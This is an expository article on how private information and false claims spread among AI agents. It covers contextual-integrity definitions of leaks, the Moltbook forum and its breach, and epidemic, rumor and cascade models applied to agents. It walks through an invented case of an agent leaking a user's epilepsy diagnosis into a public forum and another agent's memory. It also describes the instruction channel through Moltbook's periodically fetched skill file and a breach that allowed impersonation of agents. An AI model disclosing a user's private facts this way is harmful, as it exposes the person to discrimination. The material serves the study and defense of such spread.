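# How private information and rumors spread among interacting AI agents

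## AI agents, the spaces they share, and what counts as a leak or a rumor

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, uses tools such as a web browser or an email account, usually keeps a memory, and acts on someone's behalf. Many agents work alone for one person. Since early 2026, large numbers of them have also written to one another on forums, in group chats and through shared files, where other agents can read, store and repeat what they write. Private information that should have stayed with one recipient can spread this way, as can claims that nobody has checked. Researchers study both using mathematical models of human rumors and epidemics, experiments on small groups of agents, and records from platforms where agents interact.

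### How text enters and leaves an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text, and it keeps nothing from one run to the next. In each run, it can use only what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which is the text it can process at once. The agent is the program around the model. It fills the window, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and runs the model again.

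*Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) describes this loop step by step for a simulated forum, and its design is fairly typical. The program first builds a system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent receives before any conversation. In this design, the prompt contains the agent's persona, a private profile of its fictional user, the platform's rules, and the contents of a memory file named MEMORY.md. The model then writes a response. If the response contains a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to take an action such as opening a post or publishing a reply, the program executes the call and adds the result to the context. The model reads the longer context and responds again. The loop stops when a response contains no tool call or the agent reaches its limit on calls. The program then saves the memory file and includes it in the system prompt the next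 time the agent runs.

In this design, the user's private profile and strangers' posts both end up in the same context window as text. The loop has no mechanism for tracking who is allowed to see each line, so the model has to work that out from the words.

Memory makes this harder, because an agent may still have a note after losing the conversation that explained it. Agents also lose text through context compression, in which the program shortens earlier text to stay under the size limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, a collection of posts by agents, includes a complaint about compression from an agent that had registered a second account after forgetting the first. The shortened text can easily include a fact but omit the request to keep it private.

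A channel is any route by which text reaches another agent: a message, a post, a shared memory, a tool result or a file. In an invented example of how several channels connect, a woman named Ana has epilepsy and an AI agent.

1. Ana writes to her agent that she has epilepsy and needs a neurologist near home. The channel is a direct message, and the flow is the one Ana wants.
2. The agent adds a line to its memory file: "Ana has epilepsy, avoid night travel." The channel is the file. The reason Ana gave for mentioning it has already gone.
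3. Two weeks later the agent is browsing a travel forum, where another agent asks how to plan trips for people who cannot travel overnight. The memory line is in the system prompt, and the agent replies: "Ana has epilepsy, so I book day trains." The channel is a public post.
4. An agent that works for Ben, a colleague of Ana's, opens the thread. Ana's diagnosis arrives in its context window as a tool result.
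5. Ben's agent finds the tip useful and saves it, name included. The channel is a second memory file, which neither Ana nor her agent can see or edit.

Each step looks helpful on its own, and nobody attacked anything. Even if Ana's agent deleted its reply after the last step, Ben's agent would still have the note.

### When the same words are a leak

Something went wrong at step 3, but it is not obvious how to define it. Ana's agent has to be able to write "Ana has epilepsy" to a clinic, so the sentence itself can't be forbidden.

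Most researchers in this area use contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. On this account privacy is not secrecy. People keep their privacy when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. Five parameters describe a flow: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which it passes (in confidence, for instance, or with the subject's consent). A leak is a flow of private information to a recipient who should not have it, whether or not anyone intended it. Here are two flows of the sentence "Ana has epilepsy":

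| Parameter | A proper flow | A leak |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ana's agent | Ana's agent |
| Recipient | The booking agent of a neurology clinic | Any agent that opens the forum thread |
| Subject | Ana | Ana |
| Type of information | Medical diagnosis | Medical diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to arrange treatment | In public, without Ana's consent |

If Ana had told her agent to ask the forum about traveling with epilepsy, the same reply at step 3 would also have been fine, because her consent would have changed the transmission principle.

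So no filter can recognize leaks from the wording alone. Somebody has to write the norms down, and researchers do this in different ways. Wang and Jiang (2026) built test scenarios that label every fact about a user by sensitivity, from 1 (public) to 5. Facts at level 3 or above should not appear verbatim outside their own domain, such as health or finance. In one scenario, a health agent has to give dietary constraints to a social agent planning a group dinner without revealing the diagnosis behind them. The scenarios include acceptable rewordings, such as replacing a specific cancer diagnosis with "has some health considerations that limit activity". A model judge, which is a language model that reads and scores the conversation, counts a private fact as leaked whether an agent states it outright or only hints at it.

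Priyanshu and colleagues instead compare each post with patterns they compiled from the profile of that agent's user, and count the post as a leak if it matches even one. A vague hint that Wang and Jiang would count might not match any of these patterns, so the same leak rate, say 30 percent, can describe different behavior under the two rules. Because the users in both studies are fictional, the norms reflect the researchers' own judgment of what users would want.

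### Leaks, rumors, planted claims and breaches

A rumor is a claim, true or false, that agents pass on without checking it. Suppose Ben's agent reads about the day trains and then writes in another thread that Ana had a seizure on a night train, though no one told it that. The sentence is a rumor, and if it happens to be true, it is also a leak. Rumors and leaks still need different safeguards. An agent that verified every claim before repeating it would stop many rumors, but it would pass on Ana's diagnosis, which is true. Similarly, a correction may undo a mistaken belief about Ana, but no comparable step can make Ben's agent forget a true one, and publicly confirming it would make the leak worse.

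Experimenters who study belief often plant a claim they know is false. For example, they might post that a railway has banned passengers with epilepsy, then count how many agents say they agree. This stated agreement, or acceptance, is the observable sign of belief. Planting a false claim makes scoring simple because every acceptance is an error. But because the experimenters chose the claim, its wording and its sender, the result doesn't measure how often agents come up with false claims unprompted or how often they pass on true ones.

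A server breach exposes stored data without any agent disclosing it, so it is evidence about a platform's engineering rather than about what agents disclose. Breaches are easy to confuse with leaks by agents because Moltbook, the best-known forum for agents, had a serious breach in its first days. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by Wiz, the cloud security firm that investigated the breach, describes a misconfigured database that let outsiders read private messages between agents. Some of those messages contained access keys for other services. Those keys were shared once when they were put into messages and again when the server exposed the messages, and only the first reflects how agents behave.

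The same fault also let outsiders change posts and write under an agent's name. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, a person used the fault to write a dramatic post that seemed to come from an autonomous agent. A breach can therefore spread false claims as well as expose secrets.

### Moltbook and OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that turns a language model into a personal agent. The programmer Peter Steinberger released its first version in November 2025, and it was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. It runs on the user's own computer, where it can read and manage files, and it connects to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal, as Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) explains. This access makes the program useful, but it also means that an OpenClaw agent typically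 has private information that it could leak.

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum for such agents, in late January 2026 (sources give the 27th or the 28th). It copies Reddit's format. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, and they vote, follow one another and reply in nested threads. People may read the site, but only agents are meant to post.

*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026), published two days after the site launched, describes how an agent joins. The user sends the agent a link to a text file of instructions, called a "skill". The agent follows these instructions to register an account and add an entry to its list of periodic tasks. After that, whenever at least four hours have passed since its last visit, it fetches another file from the site and follows the instructions in it. Whoever controls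 the site can therefore send instructions to every agent that joined this way, separately from anything other agents post. Willison worried that the owner might abuse this channel or that someone might break into the site.

The number of agents using Moltbook depends heavily on what one counts. The homepage showed 32,912 agents when Willison wrote, and more than 1.5 million within weeks. Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind the larger number, or 88 agents per person, and noted that a simple script could register agents without limit. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that 184,909 agents posted or commented at least once between the launch and 6 October 2026, about 12 percent of the 1.5 million. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) collected data separately and reached a similar count of 183,565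 by the end of July. Only 45,507 of those accounts ever wrote a comment. The rest posted but never replied publicly, so it is hard to know whether they read anything.

Gal Nagli of Wiz said nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one, Fortune (2026) reported. The site has since added a puzzle meant to screen people out, but a person can give it to a language model. De Marzo and colleagues treat all the accounts in their data as OpenClaw agents, which seems too confident given what Wiz found, at least for the early weeks.

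Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed price and hiring its two founders, Schlicht and Ben Parr. The Decoder reported that a Meta executive stressed the value of a registry that ties verified agents to human owners, and that existing customers could keep using the site temporarily. New terms of service, issued within days, make users fully responsible for what their agents do, according to Digital Today.

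Moltbook was still running in early October 2026, with roughly 10,000 new posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day. But De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 around the launch and has since fallen by more than a factor of ten, and that only a few tens of new agents now start to post each day.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

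Moltbook is the largest public record of agents writing to one another, but Di Ciocco and colleagues point out that the model, prompt and memory behind each account are generally unknown. If an agent there writes that Ana has epilepsy, a researcher usually cannot tell whether Ana exists, or whether she agreed to the post. Researchers can use live records to find out what agents have written in public, how often, and who replied, but these records are much less useful for explaining why the agents behaved as they did.

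Controlled experiments can test why an agent discloses private information. A researcher can run Ana's agent many times on the same thread, including another agent's disclosure in half the runs and leaving it out of the rest. If Ana's agent discloses more often in the runs that include it, then exposure, meaning the presence of the other agent's text in what Ana's agent reads, caused the increase. This effect is called contagion. Such experiments are less realistic, however, because they are short and the researcher has written most of what the agent sees.

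Simulated platforms fall between the two. Researchers fill a private forum with agents, give each one an invented user, and let them interact without a script, as Priyanshu and colleagues did with a simulated copy of Moltbook. Because the researchers wrote every secret, they can measure how much the agents disclose, but it is harder to establish why. Two agents that disclose a diagnosis in the same thread may have influenced each other, or both may have been responding to a thread about health. The second possibility, called shared-cause confounding, can look just like contagion.

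Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate whether a claim will die out or reach most of a group, given a few quantities such as the chance that an agent repeats what it has read. The results depend on the values assumed for these quantities, and the values for real agents have to come from measurement.

Trials of defenses test whether a measure, such as an instruction to protect private facts, reduces leaks or the acceptance of false claims, and how much it reduces useful work. Wang and Jiang score how well the agents complete their task as well as how much they leak. Scoring both is sensible because an agent that wrote nothing would get a perfect privacy score without doing the task.

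## Mathematical models of rumors, epidemics and cascades

Most mathematical models of rumors are based on SIR, a disease model that sorts a population into three groups. Susceptible people can catch the disease, infectious people have it and can pass it on, and removed people have recovered with immunity or died. For a false claim among AI agents, the groups would be agents that have not adopted the claim, agents that are repeating it, and agents that have permanently stopped repeating it.

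### The SIR epidemic model

Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, wanted to know whether an epidemic ends only when nobody is left to infect. In modern notation, s, i and r are the susceptible, infectious and removed fractions of the population. An infectious person makes contacts that could pass on the disease at rate β, and recovers or dies at rate γ. The fractions then change as follows:

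- ds/dt = −βsi
- di/dt = βsi − γi
- dr/dt = γi

The term βsi assumes that people meet at random, so a fraction s of an infectious person's contacts are with susceptible people. Infectious periods last 1/γ on average, so one infectious person in an otherwise susceptible population infects β/γ others, a number called R0.

At the start, s is close to 1, so the second equation is approximately di/dt = (β − γ)i. Infections grow if R0 is above 1 and die out if it is below 1, a cutoff known as the epidemic threshold. As fewer people remain susceptible, each infectious person infects only R0 × s others, so infections peak when s falls to 1/R0.

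The same equations give the final size of the epidemic, meaning the fraction p of people who ever catch the disease. Dividing the first equation by the third gives ds/dr = −R0 × s. If nearly everyone starts out susceptible, the solution is s = e^(−R0 × r). At the end nobody is infectious, so r = p and s = 1 − p, which gives the final-size equation:

1 − p = e^(−R0 × p)

One solution is always p = 0. A second, positive solution exists only when R0 is above 1, and a pocket calculator is enough to find it by trial and error.

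| R0 | Fraction who ever catch the disease |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 58.3% |
| 2 | 79.7% |
| 3 | 94.0% |

Kermack and McKendrick asked whether an epidemic ends only when everyone has been infected, and they showed that it ends sooner. They also showed that an epidemic just above the threshold overshoots. With R0 = 1.1, infections peak when 90.9 percent of people are still susceptible, but new infections continue until only 82.4 percent are.

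Two other results in the same paper carry over fairly well to agents. The final-size equation still holds if infectivity rises and falls during the illness, because only total infectivity matters. By analogy, an agent that repeats a claim ten times adds equally to its final reach whether it does so in a day or over a month, though the speed of spread differs. Kermack and McKendrick also considered diseases such as malaria that pass through an intermediate host, and found that the threshold depends on the product of the two population densities. Shared files resemble such a host. If an affected agent writes a claim into two files and each file affects 0.4 more agents, on average, R is 0.8 and the claim dies out. At 0.6 agents per file, R is 1.2 and the claim can spread.

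Kermack and McKendrick compared a simplified version of their curve with weekly plague deaths in Bombay in 1905 and 1906. The curve roughly matched the data, but they warned against using the fit to estimate the model's constants, since none of their assumptions strictly held. Many mechanisms produce a curve that rises and then falls, so a good fit to the spread of a claim is weak evidence that agents pass the claim on the way people pass on a disease.

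### Rumors that stop when they are old news

People may stop telling a story because everyone seems to have heard it, whereas their recovery from a disease does not depend on whether their neighbors have caught it. The statisticians Daryl Daley and David Kendall built a model of rumors around this difference. In their short note *Epidemics and Rumours* (1964), they warned that even the qualitative behavior of rumors need not match what the analogy with epidemics suggests.

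Their model has three groups: ignorants, who have not heard the rumor; spreaders, who are telling it; and stiflers, who know it but have stopped. Three kinds of meeting change the numbers:

- When a spreader meets an ignorant, the ignorant becomes a spreader.
- When a spreader meets a stifler, the spreader becomes a stifler.
- When two spreaders meet, both become stiflers.

Daniel Maki and Maynard Thompson simplified the last rule in a 1973 textbook. In their version, when one spreader contacts another, only the one who started the contact becomes a stifler (Lebensztayn 2010, *Limit theorems for a general stochastic rumour model*). This fits messaging between agents somewhat better, since the sender learns from the reply that its news is old.

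In a large population, the Daley–Kendall and Maki–Thompson models obey the same equations. When two spreaders meet in the Daley–Kendall model, both stop spreading. In the Maki–Thompson model only one stops, but these contacts happen twice as often because either spreader can start them. *The role of multiple repetitions on the size of a rumor* (2020) gives this equivalence as the reason for using the simpler model.

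Let x, y and z be the fractions of ignorants, spreaders and stiflers, and choose the unit of time so that each spreader makes one contact per unit. A contact reaches an ignorant with probability x and someone who already knows with probability 1 − x. So:

- dx/dt = −xy
- dy/dt = xy − y(1 − x) = y(2x − 1)
- dz/dt = y(1 − x)

Belen and Pearce (2004), in *Rumours with general initial conditions*, solve these equations by treating the number of spreaders as a function of the number of ignorants. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dy/dx = 1/x − 2. If the rumor starts with a single spreader in a very large population, x is close to 1 and y is close to 0, so the solution is

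y = ln x + 2(1 − x)

The rumor ends when no spreaders remain. Setting y = 0 gives x = e^(−2(1 − x)), whose solution below 1 is x = 0.203. About 20.3 percent of the population never hears the rumor. (Some papers give 23.8 percent, which Belen and Pearce trace to a typographical error.)

If p = 1 − x is the fraction who hear the rumor, this becomes 1 − p = e^(−2p), which is the SIR final-size equation with R0 = 2. At any fraction of ignorants, the rumor has exactly twice as many active spreaders as an SIR epidemic with R0 = 2 has infectious people, so both numbers reach zero at the same fraction. Despite the R0 of 2, the first spreaders each tell far more than two people, and the last ones mostly find people who already know.

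The 20.3 percent figure also depends on every listener repeating the rumor. In Lebensztayn's more general model, some people become stiflers as soon as they hear it, much as an agent might read a claim and never mention it. If only a fraction f of listeners repeat the rumor, the same calculation gives a final-size equation with 1 + f in place of 2. With f = 0.5, the rumor reaches 58 percent of the population, and with f = 0.1 it reaches 18 percent.

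Starting a rumor with many spreaders does not ensure that everyone hears it. Belen and Pearce considered a population in which almost everyone is spreading the rumor at the start. About 37 percent (1/e) of the few who have not heard it never do, because the spreaders keep running into one another and stop spreading it.

### Why a new rumor has no threshold

An SIR epidemic with R0 below 1 dies out, but the basic rumor model has no such threshold. At the start, almost no agents have heard the rumor (x is close to 1), so dy/dt is close to y and the number of spreaders grows. Slower telling only delays this growth. In the SIR model, an infectious person recovers at a fixed rate even if nobody else is ill, whereas a spreader can stop only by meeting someone who already knows the rumor. If ten agents out of 10,000 know it, each contact has about a one in a thousand chance of stopping the sender.

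Ducasse (2026), in *Propagation of opinions on a network*, calls this a hair-trigger effect because any number of initial spreaders, however small, is enough. The effect applies only to new rumors. Since dy/dt = y(2x − 1), the number of spreaders falls from the outset if more than half the population already knows the rumor, so an old rumor cannot surge again in the model.

The result also disappears once spreaders can simply lose interest. Nekovee, Moreno and colleagues (2008), in *Theory of rumour spreading in complex social networks*, added spontaneous forgetting to the Maki–Thompson model. Let a be the rate at which a spreader tells ignorants when almost everyone is ignorant, b the rate at which it would stop if everyone it contacted already knew, and c the rate at which it forgets. On a network where everyone has about the same number of links, the final size is then

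1 − p = e^(−εp), where ε = (a + b)/(b + c)

This equation covers both models. Without stifling (b = 0), ε is a/c, which is R0 in the SIR model. Without forgetting (c = 0) and with equal telling and stifling rates, ε is 2. The rumor spreads only if ε is above 1, which is true exactly when a > c.

Stifling therefore does not affect the threshold, although it still limits the rumor's reach. Nekovee and colleagues explain that stifling requires two people who know the rumor to meet, which is very rare at the start, whereas forgetting affects every spreader from the first moment. Suppose a = 1.5 and c = 1. Without stifling, ε is 1.5 and the rumor reaches 58 percent of the population. If b is also 1.5, ε falls to 1.2 and the rumor still takes off, but it reaches only 31 percent.

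Some forgetting seems hard for AI agents to avoid, because tasks end, context windows fill up, and old posts move down the page. So claims spreading among agents probably have a threshold in most settings, and the no-threshold result is more relevant to agents with persistent memory. An agent that saves a claim to a file and stops mentioning it only when another agent replies that it already knows behaves much like a Maki–Thompson spreader.

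### Hubs and uneven networks

So far everyone has been equally likely to meet everyone else. On real platforms a few accounts have far more connections or readers than most, and these hubs make spreading easier. Moreno, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic outbreaks in complex heterogeneous networks*, calculated the threshold for an SIR epidemic on a network. Let λ be the rate at which infection passes along one link, measured against a recovery rate of 1. The epidemic can take off if λ is greater than

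(mean number of links) ÷ (mean of the squared number of links)

Squaring gives hubs a large weight, for a reason that is easy to see. An account with 200 links is 200 times as likely to be at the end of a randomly chosen link as an account with one link, so it tends to catch things early. It then has 200 chances to pass them on. Consider two invented networks of 10,000 agents, each with 10 links per agent on average:

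- If every agent has exactly 10 links, the threshold is 10/100 = 0.1.
- If 9,900 agents have 8 links and 100 hubs have 208, the mean square is 496 and the threshold is 10/496, or about 0.02.

A claim that passes along each link at a rate of 0.05 would die out in the first network and could spread in the second.

On some networks the threshold disappears. In a scale-free network, accounts with very many links are common enough that the mean square number of links keeps growing as the network gets larger. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied such networks to explain a pattern in computer virus records. Among 814 viruses recorded from 1996 to 2000, typical strains survived for 6 to 14 months, although antivirus software usually appeared within days or weeks, yet they infected only a tiny fraction of computers. Ordinary epidemic models could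 produce this pattern only if every virus happened to be just above its threshold.

They used the SIS model, in which recovered computers become susceptible again, and found that an infection can persist on a large scale-free network at any spreading rate λ, though it may remain very rare. For their network, which averages six links per computer, their approximate formula gives about 0.25 percent of computers infected at λ = 0.05. The same infection would die out if the links were evenly distributed.

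Moreno and colleagues qualify the "no threshold" result by noting that any real network is finite and so has some effective threshold, though a very small one if the network is large. Eguíluz and Klemm, in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, also found a threshold in scale-free networks with high clustering, where an account's neighbors tend to be linked to one another. Agents that mostly reply within a few communities might well form a network like that.

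Highly connected accounts, or hubs, can speed up a rumor's early spread but limit how many accounts it eventually reaches. Nekovee and colleagues compared a random network, where accounts have similar numbers of links, with a scale-free one, which has hubs. Each had a million accounts and an average of seven links per account. When spreaders stopped only by forgetting, the rumor took nearly twice as long to reach half the accounts on the random network as on the scale-free one, where it also reached more accounts in the end. When spreaders stopped only by meeting someone who already knew the rumor, it still started faster on the scale-free network but ended up reaching fewer accounts. Hubs meet many accounts that already know the rumor, so they soon become stiflers and stop passing it on.

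A rumor's spread also depends on how widely spreaders look before deciding that the story is old. Ducasse modeled a network of communities and proved that, if spreaders judge only by their own community, the rumor eventually reaches every community, moving outward like a wave. In simulations where spreaders also took distant communities into account, the rumor sometimes settled into isolated bubbles instead. An agent that searches a whole forum before posting would be closer to the second case. The bubble result comes from simulations rather than a proof, so it is unclear how general it is.

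### Superspreading

An average such as R0 can hide large differences between individuals. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005) makes this point about SARS, which certain people spread to unusually many others. The same is probably true of agents' posts, most of which attract few readers while a handful attract thousands.

A branching process models the early stage of spread as a family tree in which each affected agent independently affects a random number of others. Epidemiologists often draw this number from a negative binomial distribution with mean R and dispersion parameter k. Its variance is R + R²/k, so a smaller k means more uneven spreading.

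The probability that one agent affects nobody is (1 + R/k)^(−k). The probability q that the whole tree eventually dies out is the smallest solution of

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

because the tree dies out only if every branch growing from the first agent does. With R = 2.5, changing k alone has a dramatic effect:

| Dispersion k | Agents that affect nobody | Chance that one introduction dies out |
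|---|---|---|
| Very large (nearly even spreading) | 8% | 11% |
| 1 | 29% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 86% |

The last row is close to an early estimate for COVID-19. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put k at around 0.1, assuming an R0 between 2 and 3, which implies that roughly 10 percent of infectious people caused 80 percent of further infections. When the researchers estimated k and R0 together, k stayed between 0.04 and 0.2, but R0 ranged from 1.4 to 12. Outbreak sizes can evidently show a lot about how unevenly a disease spreads while leaving the average number of people each case infects very uncertain.

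This is a problem for experiments on agents. If k is 0.1, a single false claim planted on a simulated forum would die out 86 times in 100, even though R is 2.5. Ten separate introductions would give about a 78 percent chance of at least one lasting chain. Researchers therefore need to plant many claims and report how unevenly agents spread them, as well as the average.

### Cascade models and complex contagion

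If researchers know which agents can message which others, they can follow a claim from agent to agent instead of tracking fractions of a population. David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos compared two ways of doing this in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003).

In the independent cascade model, an agent that has just adopted a claim gets one chance to pass it to each neighbor that hasn't. Each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, whatever else the neighbor has heard. In the linear threshold model, each neighbor has a weight, and an agent adopts the claim once the combined weight of the neighbors that have adopted it reaches the agent's threshold. (Economists also speak of informational cascades, in which people reasonably follow earlier choices in place of their own information, but that is a theory of inference rather than of transmission.)

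The idea of thresholds comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others they must see rioting before they join. Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, each person who joins prompts the next, and everyone ends up rioting. If the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, the riot stops at one person. The two crowds have almost the same average threshold, so the average is not enough to predict the result.

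In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), Damon Centola and Michael Macy call a contagion complex when people need to hear from several sources before they adopt it, as they might before joining a risky protest. A simple contagion needs only one contact, so a single link between distant groups speeds it up. That link is often useless for a complex contagion, which needs several links so that someone in the other group hears from more than one source.

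The linear threshold model does not always require more than one exposure. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos draw each threshold at random between 0 and 1, so the first neighbor to adopt raises the probability of adoption by as much as an equally weighted second or third. A single exposure reliably fails only if thresholds are fixed above the weight of one neighbor.

Rumor models can also include repeated exposure. *The Maki-Thompson model with random awareness* (2025) places a random number of awareness stages between ignorant and spreader, which represents the need to hear something more than once. But Centola and Macy's argument is about separate sources, and an agent that counts the same post twice would meet the model's requirement for repeated exposure while having only one source.

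### Six agents by hand

A small example shows how much the choice of model can matter. Agents A, B and C can all write to one another, and so can D, E and F. The only link between the two groups is between C and D. Agent A starts with a claim.

In the independent cascade, each attempt succeeds with probability one half, so a coin toss can decide it. In the threshold version, all neighbors count equally and an agent adopts the claim once at least half of its neighbors have. The table shows one run of each.

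| Step | Independent cascade | Linear threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fails with B and succeeds with C | B adopts (1 of 2 neighbors); C does not (1 of 3) |
| 2 | C succeeds with B and with D | C adopts (2 of 3 neighbors) |
| 3 | D fails with E and succeeds with F | D does not adopt (1 of 3 neighbors) |
| 4 | F fails with E | No change |
| Result | A, B, C, D and F have the claim | A, B and C have the claim |

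The threshold run always ends this way, with three agents holding the claim, but the outcome of the independent cascade depends on the coin flips. The claim stays with A in 25 percent of runs and reaches all six agents in 12.5 percent. Agent C gets it with probability 0.625, either directly or through B, so D gets it with probability 0.3125. The probabilities for all six agents add up to 2.95, which is the average number of agents that end up with the claim.

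The two models therefore give almost the same average number of agents reached, but only one allows the claim to cross to the other trio. An experimenter who reported only the average could not tell which model fit better.

Adding a link between B and D sharpens the contrast. In the independent cascade, the new link can only help the claim spread, and D's chance of getting it rises to 50 percent. In the threshold version, B now has three neighbors, and having one of the three hold the claim is no longer enough. C is in the same position, so the claim never spreads beyond A.

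But this result depends on the threshold being a fraction of an agent's neighbors. Suppose instead that each agent adopts the claim once two neighbors have, however many neighbors it has, and that A and B start with the claim. C adopts it in either network. D hears only from C in the original network and does not adopt it, but with the new link D hears from both B and C, and adopts it. The extra link helps the claim spread, as Centola and Macy would expect. So anyone who wants to slow false claims by removing links between agents first needs to know how those agents respond to repeated exposure.

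### Doubtful assumptions for language-model agents

Researchers built these models for people and diseases, and several of the usual simplifications look shaky for language-model agents.

Basic epidemic models use a fixed transmission rate. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (Chung, Chaddha and colleagues, 2026) points out that recommendation systems change the contact rate by promoting emotionally charged material. On a forum that ranks posts by votes, a claim that gets early votes gains more readers, so its rate of spread depends on its history. *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao, 2026) lets the transmission rate vary with the sentiment, popularity and length of posts. This reduced the model's error by 5.5 percent on Twitter data about COVID-19 misinformation. The gain is modest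 for three extra coefficients, and people wrote the posts, so the result is weak evidence either way about AI agents.

Sikosana and colleagues also object, incorrectly, that the SIR model predicts near-universal exposure whenever R0 is above 1. The fixed rates they fitted to the same data, 0.204 for transmission and 0.139 for disengagement, give an R0 of about 1.5, for which the final-size equation predicts about 56 percent exposure.

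The hub results assume that an account with 200 links passes a claim along each one as readily as an account with two. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, compared this assumption with a fixed budget that each sender divides among its neighbors. In one of their examples with fixed exposure per link, R rises from 0.64 with 16 links per agent to 1.2 with 30. With a fixed total budget, R is 0.6 regardless of the number of links. A public post resembles the first case, since it can reach another reader with no extra effort from the author. An agent with a limited number of tool calls for direct messages is closer to the second. The same agents could therefore be above the threshold on a forum and below it in private messages.

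The models also assume that a claim stays the same as it spreads. Language models constantly summarize and paraphrase, so "some passengers reported delays" may become "the railway is unreliable". A researcher who counts only exact repeats will underestimate R, while one who counts any related statement will mistake similar remarks made independently for transmission. Rewording can also change whether private information leaks, since an agent may drop a name from a diagnosis or add one.

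Permanent recovery is also doubtful. An agent that has accepted a correction can lose it when its program compresses the context or starts a new session, and then accept the same false claim again. Niu and colleagues model this by letting corrected agents become susceptible again at a set rate. SIS may be a better starting point than SIR for agents with short memories. For agents with persistent files, the greater concern is that a false claim will outlast its correction if the program saves only the claim.

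The assumption of independent contacts may be the most misleading for agents. Many run the same model with similar system prompts, so if one repeats a claim, others are likely to as well. Suppose ten agents read a post and each has a 10 percent chance of repeating it. On average one agent repeats it, so R is 1 whether or not their decisions are independent. The chance that nobody repeats it is 35 percent if they decide independently, but 90 percent if they are identical copies that decide alike. In the other 10 percent of cases, all ten copies repeat it. Copies therefore produce rare, large bursts that resemble superspreading, even without a hub. They also make repeated exposure harder to interpret, because five agents running one model are hardly five separate sources.

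### How a secret differs from a disease

The number of people or agents reached is a sensible measure of the harm from an epidemic or a false claim. Health officials can reasonably accept a few cases if they keep R below 1, since each chain of infection then dies out. With R = 0.5, a chain that starts with one case averages two cases in total.

A leaked secret can cause harm even if it reaches only one recipient. If Ana's agent, from the earlier example, reveals her epilepsy to her employer's agent, which tells nobody, R is 0, but Ana may still lose her job. The harm to her depends on who received the information, whereas final size counts every recipient equally, including those entitled to know, such as her doctor's agent.

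In the six-agent example, information reached almost the same number of agents on average in both models. Suppose A, B and C are allowed to know a secret, and D works for someone who must not learn it. The secret never spreads beyond A, B and C in the threshold model, but it reaches D in 31 percent of independent cascade runs. That risk matters far more to the person concerned than the average of 2.95 agents reached.

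A more useful measure for secrets is the probability of at least one disclosure to a wrong recipient. If an agent has n independent opportunities to leak a secret and leaks it with probability u each time, this probability is 1 − (1 − u)^n. An agent that leaks 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of leaking at least once in 100 opportunities. This can happen even if no recipient passes the secret on, so a network can be bad at keeping secrets even when no information spreads widely through it.

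Removal also means something different, since a recovered patient no longer has the disease but a stifler still knows the rumor, just as Ben's agent keeps its note about Ana. The onward spread of a secret still matters, because each new recipient can misuse the secret and makes it harder to trace. But for many secrets the first wrong disclosure matters most, and epidemic models usually take that event as their starting point.

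## Spreading models fitted to networks of language models

In 2026 several research groups tried to estimate the rates in spreading models from logs of agents at work. Most of them studied teams of three to six agents solving a task together. The rates in these teams are probably higher than they would be among strangers, because team members are supposed to build on what the others write, whereas an agent reading a forum can ignore a post.

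### From agents' logs to equations

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tracks a single false claim through a team of agents. The paper calls this claim an atomic falsehood, meaning the smallest statement that is wrong on its own, whether it contradicts the facts or the documents an agent was given. An agent adopts the falsehood if its output states the claim or reaches a conclusion that depends on it. Quoting the claim to reject it does not count.

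The team becomes a directed graph, with an arrow from one agent to another if the first agent's output enters the second one's context window. Each agent holds the falsehood with some probability s, which changes every round:

new s = (1 − δ)s + (1 − s)f

Here δ is the chance that an agent drops the falsehood in a given round, whether by forgetting it, checking it or accepting a correction. The chance that an agent without the falsehood picks it up is f. As in the independent cascade, every agent it reads makes a separate attempt to pass the falsehood on. If each attempt by an agent that holds it succeeds with probability β, then

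f = 1 − (1 − βs₁)(1 − βs₂)…

with one bracket for each agent it reads. A bracket is the chance that one attempt fails, so the product is the chance that they all fail. Suppose β is 0.4 and an agent reads two others, one that certainly holds the falsehood and one that holds it with probability 0.5. Then f is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.52.

### The threshold for ten agents

While the falsehood is rare, an agent seldom gets it from two sources at once, so f is close to β times the sum of the probabilities that the agents it reads have adopted the falsehood. Each round then multiplies adoption by about 1 − δ + βρ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 everywhere else. Adoption grows if βρ > δ.

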